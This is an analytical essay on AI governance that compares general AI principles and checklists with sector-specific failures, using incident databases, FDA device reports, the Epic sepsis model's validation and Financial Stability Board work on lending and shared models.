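Experts can have a view on where AI is likely to fail before any database records the failures. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, cited earlier as evidence that government documents lack detail about sectors, uses expert ratings from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as its benchmark. In that anonymous three-round survey, 272 experts scored each sector's vulnerability to each of 24 risks from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Information, finance and national security scored as the most vulnerable sectors. For 18 of the risks, the experts also saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue, so their scores probably reflect fears of disaster as well as everyday failures.

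The documents are 684 federal laws, orders, proposals and pieces of guidance about AI, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. A language model scored how fully each one covered each risk and each of 14 sectors. A document got the middle score for a brief mention and the top score for an explicit description of governance measures, typically in several sentences or a paragraph.

The researchers then calculated breadth, the share of all documents that mention a sector or risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that received the top score. Finance and insurance appear in 93 of the 684 documents, a breadth of 14%, and 36 of those 93 mentions received the top score, a depth of 39%. Health care has a breadth of 25% and the same depth. National security is far higher on both, at 61% and 68%.

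To compare the documents with the ratings, the researchers calculated a divergence score for every pair of a sector and a risk:

divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share

The divergence is the experts' median rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, minus the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. For fraud in finance, the median rating was 5, which becomes (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, scams and manipulation, 20% also mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

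A second version of the score accounts for depth by replacing the share with √(share × adjusted depth), where the adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. The 0.1 gives some credit to sectors that are mentioned only briefly. Suppose that the share is 0.20 and that 40% of the documents on both fraud and finance describe governance measures in detail. The adjusted depth would be 0.46, √(0.20 × 0.46) would be about 0.30, and the divergence would be 0.70.

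The researchers calculated each sector's overall score by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging them and taking the square root. Finance has the largest gap when they consider breadth alone, and finance and health care have the largest gaps when they include depth.

The 0.80 is less alarming than it looks, because it would fall to zero only if every federal document that mentions AI fraud also mentioned finance, including one about plagiarism in scientific research. The researchers accept that this isn't a sensible target and recommend using the scores only to rank sectors. The score also squares the difference between attention and rating, so a sector that received more attention than its rating implied would score worse too.

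The researchers stress that a gap in their scores doesn't necessarily mean a sector is poorly governed, because they scored only documents specifically about AI and not general laws, such as a ban on discrimination in lending. This omission probably affects finance and health care more than most sectors, since they are among the most heavily regulated.

The depth scores are more informative about checklists than counts of mentions, because they are closer to measuring operational coverage. For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe in any detail how to deal with it. Unfair discrimination, for example, comes up in 87 documents, of which 37 earned the top score for depth. But a document could earn that score with a clear paragraph about who must file which report, without saying what to test.

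### Who generative AI has harmed

The comparisons so far put each incident in a single category of harm. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) recorded up to two kinds of harm per incident, who suffered the harm, and how it came about, listing as many failure modes as applied. They searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and found 499 incidents involving generative AI. Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, then coded each incident separately and settled every disagreement by discussion.

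Most incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. Typical victims were the subjects of fake images, organisations that unknowingly received AI-written material, and society at large. Users were most often harmed by hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact.

The most common failure mode was malicious use, which occurred in 198 incidents. Another 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating with a chatbot. Problems with how developers collected and used data occurred in 86 incidents, and hallucination in 56.

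These figures suggest that a typical checklist could not have prevented a large share of recorded incidents. Organisations use checklists to examine the systems they build or buy, but criminals don't complete them before committing fraud. Li and colleagues describe several companies that lost money to deepfake impersonations of their executives. Any AI checklists these companies had would probably have been irrelevant, because the companies weren't the ones using AI. A rule in the finance department's procedures that staff must telephone a known number before making a large payment would have been more useful.

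In contrast, an earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, by Velázquez and colleagues, concluded that most victims were people directly using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to harm strangers. They may be right, but the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, which may explain some of the difference.

When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed that it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong.

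The best evidence here for sector-specific lists comes from incidents in which someone presented AI-generated falsehoods to a court. Li and colleagues coded several of these as both hallucination and improper use, which they define as using AI, without properly checking the result, for work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards. The harm would not have occurred without both failures. A general list might include checking that the output is accurate. A law firm's list could include looking up every cited case in a legal database, which would catch the invented ones.

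Li and colleagues conclude that governing AI well is "necessarily application-specific". Their main evidence is that text generators tend to fail differently from image, video and audio generators, which doesn't show that failures differ between industries. A bank and a hospital that both use a chatbot, for example, could share the same warning about hallucination.

### Incidents checked against the rules

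A list could also include the right precaution but have no effect because nobody took it. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to find out how often this happens. They started from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 1,123 from 2020 to 2026 that seemed relevant to how organisations govern AI after deploying it. They then removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, leaving 480 to analyse.

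They compared these incidents with the provisions of three frameworks that apply once a system is in use. From the EU's AI Act they took the duties to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents. From the NIST framework they took monitoring, response, communication, withdrawal of faulty systems and accountability. The third framework was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A program searched each incident's reports and database entry for signs of compliance, including words about recalls, shutdowns or notifying the authorities, and classed the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

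According to this analysis, organisations didn't comply with the AI Act's monitoring duty in 77.1% of the incidents. Only 0.4% of incidents showed evidence of the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before risky uses of personal data. Organisations recalled, suspended or removed the faulty system in some form in 57.5% of incidents, though usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

The word "non-compliant" is misleading here. The EU didn't adopt the AI Act until 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so a company in 2021 couldn't have broken them. The evidence also comes mostly from news stories, and a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest is unlikely to mention whether someone completed a data protection form. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment, and recommend that future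 work compare it with experts' decisions. For now, the 77.1% is better read as the share of incidents with no sign of monitoring in the public record.

Their most striking result has a similar weakness. Organisations found only 24 of their 480 failures through internal monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits exposed the rest. In 87.5% of those 24 cases, the organisation at least partly complied with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the other cases. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. But the program also considered how an incident came to light when deciding whether an organisation had complied. A company that discovered its own fault was therefore very likely to count as monitoring its system, so much of the difference follows from the definition.

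Outsiders discovered 95% of the failures in the study's sample, as people who put enforcement first would expect. This can't be the rate for all AI failures, because newspapers seldom report a fault that a company finds and fixes quietly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents, and automated monitors presumably caught most of the others. Many of those were probably technical faults that harmed nobody, but the contrast suggests that engineers' records can look quite different from journalists' records.

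### Why incident counts can't rank sectors

It would be convenient to count the incidents in health care, finance and hiring and give the longest checklist to the sector with the most. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why this doesn't work. A count of incidents mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

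Incident counts alone don't show which sector's AI fails more often. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents from hiring and 20 from lending. If hiring software made ten million decisions and lending software made one million, lending had five times as many recorded incidents per decision. If lending failures were also half as likely as hiring failures to reach the press, lending's true rate would be ten times as high as hiring's. Nobody knows the real rates for most uses of AI, because companies don't have to publish how many decisions their systems make.

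Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three quantities for one kind of harm, conversations in which a chatbot encourages or fails to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. To estimate the real number of such conversations among American users, they combined surveys and web traffic data with figures from OpenAI, including how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent and how often its models respond badly.

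Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm grew from about 4 million to 12 million, while those with harmful responses grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The database missed almost all of the harm, greatly exaggerated its growth, and couldn't show that chatbots were responding better. The estimates are rough because they assume that people use other companies' chatbots as they use OpenAI's and get similar responses. Mengesha and colleagues give only about 59% probability to their conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell.

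Incident counts also depend on how each database collects them. In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The OECD's software groups news stories into events using a four-day window, so a lawsuit reported months after an accident can become a second incident. A small group of 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received.

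### Which failures go unrecorded

Mengesha and colleagues count six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and make a record. The record must reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, only one case in 64 would enter the database.

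The filters favour dramatic, English-language stories about an identifiable victim of an obviously AI-driven product. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a failure that would probably go unrecorded. A lender outside the English-speaking world uses a credit model that marks applicants down for living in particular areas. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

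That example is very close to what sector critics have in mind. Lenders that reject good borrowers, hospitals that miss sick patients and employers that filter out good applicants all cause harm that the victims can't easily see. A patient who didn't get a follow-up call can't know that a ranking tool put her last. Incident databases are probably weakest on the kinds of failure that critics and defenders of general principles disagree about, so a low count in the data isn't evidence that these failures are rare.

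Slow harms are also under-represented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion rarely produces a single event to report. No incident in that collection includes a child's own account. The study coded only the failure closest to each harm, so its totals omit any contributing causes.

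Changes in press coverage can distort trends too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while familiarity makes each new incident less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that under-reporting has the larger effect.

### The same category, different causes

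Writing a useful checklist item requires knowing why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that public databases mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad groups and spot trends. The details that would explain a failure, such as logs, test results and records of who approved the system, usually stay inside the company. Some of this may change as laws begin to require reports to regulators, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities who receive reports under the EU's AI Act don't have to publish them.

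The categories also don't distinguish between industries. Rao and colleagues use "system safety and failures" for a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers. A sepsis alarm that sounds too late to help would go in the same category, although the two cases need quite different checks.

Finer categories would help, but Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any scheme can cover every incident without overlaps and still be detailed enough to be informative. Other researchers prefer to organise the records by industry. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on India, criticises existing databases for their limited focus on sectors and recommends a separate reporting system for telecoms, backed by regulators.

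A checklist could match the incident shares in Rao and colleagues' table exactly and still miss a fault. Of its 100 items, 27 would cover discrimination and toxicity, 24 system failures, 22 misuse, and so on. A hospital could work through all 27 items on discrimination and toxicity, learning to compare selection rates, remove offensive language and publish a statement on diversity. If none of those items was to count the ill patients its tool had missed in each group, the hospital would still fail the same people. A second hospital with only that item on its list would find the fault, even though its list would match the table very poorly.

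Individual incidents are therefore more useful than totals for testing a checklist. A reviewer could take a well-documented failure, give the checklist to someone who doesn't know what went wrong, and see whether any item leads them to the cause. The cause must already be known, so suitable cases are more likely to come from investigations, lawsuits and regulators' files than from newspapers. Regulators' records of faulty medical devices may supply some, but a bank that quietly repairs a bad credit model may leave no public record.

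## Health care: how AI fails there and what general principles catch

News-based incident databases miss many failures, but medical device regulators keep their own records. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. The agency also lists the devices it knows to use AI, so researchers can match the reports to those devices.

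### Device reports and recalls

An early analysis by Australian researchers covered 266 reports about 25 devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with data input contributed to 218 of the reports (82%), but few of them involved the biased or badly coded data that AI principles warn about. In 203 of the 218, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a scan that stopped halfway. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 25 reports described an algorithm that produced a wrong result.

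Only 18 of the reports concerned how people used a device, but 10 of those described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the other 248, or about four times the rate. In five cases, a home heart monitor displayed a normal rhythm while its owner was having a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular heartbeats but not heart attacks, as its label stated, yet at least one owner delayed going to hospital because of the result. The true difference in harm is probably smaller than fourfold, since people have little reason to report a mistake that hurt nobody.

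*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, typically after about 15 months. In a recall, the manufacturer removes a device from the market or corrects it. Ren and colleagues combined the MAUDE reports with safety notices that manufacturers published in 18 European countries, sorted the problems into standard categories, and estimated how each category related to the rate of recall.

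Devices with reported use problems had about 3.3 times the recall rate of otherwise similar devices, and devices with reports coded "insufficient information" had 3.1 times the rate. That code means a report had too little detail to show what went wrong. It doesn't refer to missing clinical studies, which Ren and colleagues examined separately. Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% credible intervals, the ranges in which the true ratio probably lies, are 0.97 to 10.71 for use problems and 0.90 to 12.87 for insufficient information, so both just include 1, which would mean no difference.

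The link between reports and recalls may also be partly circular. European safety notices announce corrections to a device, so one fault can produce both a notice in Germany and a recall in America. And 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report or notice to warn of the recall.

Another study of recalls seems to contradict the finding about use. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, classified 162 recalls by the root cause on record with the FDA. Software design accounted for 42%, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. Only two recalls had "use error" as their cause.

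Both results could be right. If nurses kept misreading a screen, their reports would go under problems of use, but a manufacturer that redesigned the screen might well record the cause as software design. The difference between the two categories is also tiny in Ren and colleagues' data, where 12 of the recalled devices had reported problems of use and 11 had reported software problems. I would not conclude from either study that misuse causes more recalls than bad software does.

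### What the files leave out

When the FDA clears a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence that hospitals can use to see how the device performs. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. For 91.3% of the devices, the summary contained no bias assessment, meaning no separate results by sex, age, race or any other grouping. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported what happened to patients, such as whether they survived.

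A manufacturer may have run tests that the summary doesn't mention, so the 91.3% reflects only what a buyer can find out. Reporting on bias has improved, with 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards having a reported bias assessment, up from 2.5% before. But the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 37% to 13% over the same period.

Lin and colleagues also found 489 adverse events on record for 36 of the devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These records do not establish whether the other 655 devices were safe or whether AI caused the injuries. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, using 943 reports linked to a somewhat different set of 823 devices.

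None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. A report's category also doesn't establish what caused the event. The two reports categorized as "death" were about the same blood glucose monitor, but neither report's text gave any sign that the monitor was involved. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, yet the event remained on file as an injury from an AI device.

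Like incident counts, the number of reports can't show how risky a device is without a record of how often people use it. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, some from customers who had used expired test strips. Its manufacturer may also be more conscientious about reporting than others.

Some faults also never appear as an event. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The model is badly wrong, but no single patient's outcome can show it, since a person with an 80% chance of illness may still be healthy. A single outcome also can't show that a model has become worse because the hospital's patients have changed. Doctors who find a triage tool useless may just ignore it, and nobody has to report that.

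### The sepsis alarm

Researchers found the best-documented failure of this kind by testing a sepsis prediction tool on a whole hospital's patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, offered hospitals a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

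*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%. At the alert level the researchers used, a score of 6 or more, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18.1%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 843, which is 33%. The share of alerts that were correct follows from these three percentages:

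correct share of alerts = (share of stays with sepsis × share of sepsis cases caught) / share of stays with an alert

= (0.066 × 0.33) / 0.181 ≈ 0.12

Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis, partly because sepsis is uncommon. The model raised no alert in 83% of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, but the other 17% produced 6,128 false alarms, compared with 843 correct alerts. A model that raised the same number of alerts and caught every case would still have been right only 37% of the time. But the model was also weak, doing less than twice as well as chance. If it had chosen 6,971 stays at random, 6.6% of its alerts would have been correct.

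Some of the correct alerts weren't much use because doctors had already started treatment. Only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

The model looked much better in Epic's own tests. A common measure of such models is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that Michigan's researchers found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It puts the average across outside studies at 0.65.

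Much of the disagreement was about who counted as having sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the university's researchers said Epic had relied on billing codes alone and called that definition imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A model can score well on such a test by relying on what doctors have just done.

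Epic has since replaced its original sepsis model. The second version, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, suspected infection with signs of failing organs, instead of billing codes, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, using live scores. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site.

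Most alerts were still false. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, but only 1.8% of the visits analysed there involved sepsis, and 20% of alerts were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University the AUROC was lower, but sepsis was more than three times as common and 26% of alerts were correct.

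The alert level needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

Wong and colleagues' results have limits. All four sites had tuned the model to their own patients, so its performance without tuning is unknown. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed wasn't recorded as a miss. The study also didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

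### What the guidance would have prompted

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and companies, published AI guidance written for hospitals. The guidance is voluntary and covers seven areas, and they describe it as "an initial, high-level document". Part of it comes from general sources. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists the NIST framework among the documents the guidance's writers reviewed.

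In May 2026 CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks in eight areas, with baseline controls, examples and tools for each hospital to interpret for itself. The Joint Commission launched a certificate the next week.

For each of four failures, the table lists the relevant items in the NIST framework and its online playbook, then those in the 2025 guidance. The health items come from the law firm Robinson Cole and from *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in the medical journal *JAMA*. The last column lists what someone would still have to settle before running a check.

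| Failure | General framework | Health guidance | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm misses most cases and is usually wrong | Test in conditions like those of actual use, and keep assessing performance | Test on local data, and monitor tools that drive clinical decisions first | How many false alarms staff can handle, and how early an alert must come |
| Billing codes decide who counts as having sepsis | Set standards for data quality | Use representative data to train and validate tools | Whether the codes match what doctors would diagnose |
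| Owner of a heart monitor takes a normal result to rule out a heart attack | Define what the system is for and who will use it | Train clinicians and staff for their particular roles | How to warn people who bought the device themselves |
| Ranking tool misses more ill patients in one group | Evaluate the fairness issues found earlier | Ask the vendor for bias data, and audit for bias regularly | Which errors to compare, and whether illness records are equally complete |

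The general framework nominally covers all four failures, and its coverage of the sepsis alarm is close to operational. NIST suggests that organisations regularly assess a system's performance after deployment, and a hospital that did this seriously would have counted its missed cases. The health guidance is a little more direct, since a manager can assign "test on local data" to an analyst.

Testing on local data doesn't fix errors in billing codes, though. If a hospital had checked the old alarm against its own billing records, it might have reproduced Epic's good results and concluded that the alarm worked. NIST suggests that policies include standards for data quality, but codes that met them could still be wrong about who was ill. To catch this, a checklist would need an item such as "compare the outcome label with a sample of cases that doctors have reviewed". The CHAI playbooks may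 well help with this kind of detail, and hospitals can add such a check themselves if they think of it.

A better hospital checklist would also do little about the heart monitor failure, because the monitor's owners aren't patients or staff of any hospital when they use it. The FDA and the manufacturer can reach them through labelling and design.

The advice to ask the vendor about bias is sensible, but Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that buyers will often find nothing in the public summary to check the answer against. A hospital would then have to run its own comparison, which takes staff that a small one may not have. In slides for community health centres, hosted by the New York association CHCANYS, CHAI acknowledges thin data infrastructure and offers free worksheets, registers and checklists "ready to use/adapt". These will save work, but their effect depends on how many users adapt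 them.

### Data quality and user error as general categories

Defenders of general principles can reasonably reply that bad data and user error aren't peculiar to medicine, and that any decent framework addresses both. The device studies partly support this. Ren and colleagues sorted problems with an international list of codes that regulators also use for pacemakers and artificial knees, and problems of use still stood out. Chen and colleagues found that the leading causes of recall were broadly similar for AI devices and medical devices in general, though the proportions differed.

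I think this reply is right about how to sort failures but much less convincing about how to find them. The heading "data" would cover a scanner arm that moves by itself, which needs an engineer; an expired test strip, which needs a clearer warning on the packet; and a billing code used in place of a diagnosis, which needs a panel of doctors. Someone who read that data problems contributed to 82% of reports, and then checked training data for bias, would have missed nearly all of what those reports described.

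On the other hand, it took little medical knowledge to ask whether the sepsis alarm worked. Any statistician would have asked how many cases it missed and how many of its alerts were false. Medical knowledge was needed next, to decide who really had sepsis and how early a warning had to come to be useful. This fits the division of labour that defenders of common principles have in mind, and the Michigan researchers worked this way four years before the Joint Commission's guidance appeared.

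The sector critics could still say that most hospitals didn't manage it, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them internally. But I doubt that the wording of a checklist was the main obstacle. An Epic spokesperson quoted by the journalist Anuja Vaidya said that the company already advises customers to validate its models locally. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model, four years after the Michigan results and nearly three years after Epic released a better one. Some may have had decent reasons, such as the cost of switching or a setting that suited their patients, but I doubt that a missing instruction to check explains most of these cases.

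That gives some support to people who put enforcement first, and the new certificate is a modest test of their view. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training, but it is voluntary. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the Joint Commission certifies the hospital and not its tools. A certified hospital could in principle still be running the old sepsis alarm, although the monitoring standards should lead staff to count its alerts.

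## Finance: how AI fails there and what general principles catch

A bank can check a lending model against borrowers who defaulted, much as a hospital can check a sepsis alarm by counting the cases it missed. Banks had staff doing this long before most organisations published AI principles, so some failures in finance are fairly easy for a general checklist to catch. Other failures arise between firms, when many of them buy the same model or react to the same signal. Every firm can then pass its own tests while the market as a whole treats some customers badly.

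Much of the recent official work on these failures comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities but can't bind them.

### Models that no longer fit conditions

A credit model learns from past borrowers, so its predictions go wrong when new borrowers start to behave differently. The pandemic changed borrowers' behavior, and about a third of the banks in a 2020 Bank of England survey reported that it had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. The FSB's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists the same risk for financial firms, since models trained on historical data may do worse in new market conditions.

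The report also describes a success that is hard to judge. A large regional bank uses machine learning to spot small and medium-sized businesses that are running short of cash. In 2022 it identified more than 95% of the loans that went bad, and did so at least three months before the businesses had trouble repaying. More than 80% of the businesses it flagged avoided default, which the FSB attributes to early help such as easier repayment terms.

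But a business that was never in danger also avoids default. If the bank flagged 1,000 businesses and 200 defaulted, it might have rescued most of the other 800, or most might have been false alarms. The FSB gives no figure for false alarms. A good result in 2022 is also weak evidence of how the model would do in a recession.

General lists cover this failure reasonably well. NIST suggests that organisations keep assessing a system after deployment, and a bank that did so would compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The difficulty specific to lending is that a five-year loan can take years to go bad, and in the meantime the bank keeps lending on the same faulty predictions. A useful checklist for lenders would name an earlier warning sign, such as a change in the kind of people who apply.

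### Impersonation fraud

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

Banks face similar tricks when people open accounts. The FSB describes a digital bank that already compared each new customer's face with its database. The bank added software that examines the background of the photo, because criminals who open many accounts to move stolen money may photograph several "customers" in the same place. A general list is unlikely to include a check like that. The check may not stay useful for long, since criminals can change the background once they know banks look at it.

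The FSB also points out that a firm can be at risk from not using AI if it becomes less able to detect fraud. A checklist that staff open only when they build or buy an AI system won't catch this risk. At one large international bank, an AI agent now proposes new fraud detection rules, and the fraud team approves each one before it is used. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though other changes at the bank could explain part of that.

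### Refusals that nobody can explain

American law has long required lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. This was easy when lenders used scorecards, which add or subtract points for each fact about an applicant, because the lender could see which facts lost the applicant the most points. In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so the lender has to estimate which facts mattered.

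According to the FSB, when nobody understands how an AI system reaches its decisions, it becomes harder, among other things, to confirm that the system complies with the law, detect bias, and tell causes from correlations. Concern about explaining AI's outputs is one reason banks have been slower to use AI for core decisions than for back-office work.

However, a missing explanation isn't evidence that the decision was wrong. In 2019 some holders of the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, complained that women received much lower credit limits than their husbands. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's transparency and customer service. Better explanations might have prevented much of the suspicion.

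Nearly every set of AI principles mentions transparency, but a lender could meet this principle by giving its engineers a chart of the model's most influential inputs. A refused applicant needs a reason, such as that her debts are too high for her income, so that she can correct a mistake or apply again later. A general list could include the questions of who needs the explanation and what they will do with it. A careful lender who answered them would give applicants most of the information they need.

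### Three lenders and one model

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that such an applicant is refused by all three after applying to each is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three use the same model, data and cut-off, anyone refused by one is refused by all, so the chance is 10%.

| Lenders that wrongly refuse the applicant | Applicants, with three independent models | Applicants, with one shared model |
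|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | 9,000 |
| One | 2,430 | 0 |
| Two | 270 | 0 |
| All three | 10 | 1,000 |

In both cases, each lender's error rate is 10% and the lenders issue 3,000 wrong refusals in total. With the shared model, fewer people are refused by at least one lender, but 1,000 can't borrow from anyone, compared with 10 when the models are independent.

It is unrealistic to assume that lenders' mistakes are fully independent, since lenders often buy the same credit records. If mistakes in those records caused half of each lender's wrong refusals and the other half were independent, about 501 of the 10,000 people would be refused everywhere, even though every lender had built its own model. The 10 in the table is therefore a best case, and adopting a shared model does less additional harm when lenders already share bad data.

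A shared model may also be more accurate. If it wrongly refused only 4% of good applicants, the three lenders would issue 1,200 wrong refusals instead of 3,000, and each would have a sound business reason to buy it. But all three would refuse the same 400 people, who would have nowhere to borrow. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this reliance on a shared model "algorithmic monoculture". They proved that firms can make worse choices overall by adopting the same model, even when it is the more accurate option for each firm individually.

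Shared errors are also harder to correct. With independent models, 9,990 of the 10,000 people get a loan somewhere, and their repayments give lenders evidence that some refusals were mistakes. The 1,000 people refused by the shared model can't provide that evidence unless a fourth lender takes them on. Only the applicants see all three of their refusals, and each could reasonably conclude that her own finances are to blame.

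### Who could find a shared fault

A lender working alone through a checklist couldn't find this problem, because its own figures would be identical in both columns of the table even if it could measure its wrong refusals perfectly. An item such as "find out which other lenders use this model" would be relevant, but competitors have little reason to answer and the supplier may treat its client list as confidential. A regulator or the supplier is much better placed to check.

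The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed authorities from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how firms use AI, but only a few collected any on whether AI makes firms act alike. The FSB found no direct measure of this effect, such as a stress test of how different firms' models interact, and little evidence so far that it has affected markets.

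Its main concern is trading, where similar models might lead many firms to sell the same assets at once. One early piece of evidence is a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, cited by the FSB, which found that trading volumes, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were all associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that many investors depend on one supplier, but it doesn't establish that they trade in the same direction.

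The FSB proposes that authorities count how many firms use each widely used model. That would help with lending as well as trading, but the survey found that firms report modified models inconsistently. Some firms that buy a model and then modify it report it as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. Three lenders that each modified the same bought model could therefore be counted as using three independent models.

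Telling firms to choose different suppliers may not work either. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a Bank for International Settlements summary of earlier FSB work, notes that firms rely on a few dominant providers of AI hardware and cloud services. According to the FSB, firms often have to use one of the leading pre-trained models or go without generative AI.

### Twelve practices that would suit a hospital

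DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the sound practices that the FSB published in final form on 15 October 2026. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight concern particular systems: risk assessment, the choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers.

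Almost any hospital could adopt this list after removing the word "financial". The FSB's members are financial authorities, so even a sector body may write a text that isn't specific to its sector. The list covers the shared-model failure only through its practice on suppliers, which includes supply-chain concentration. Even under that practice, each firm manages its own dependence on the supplier, and nobody is responsible for adding up refusals across firms.

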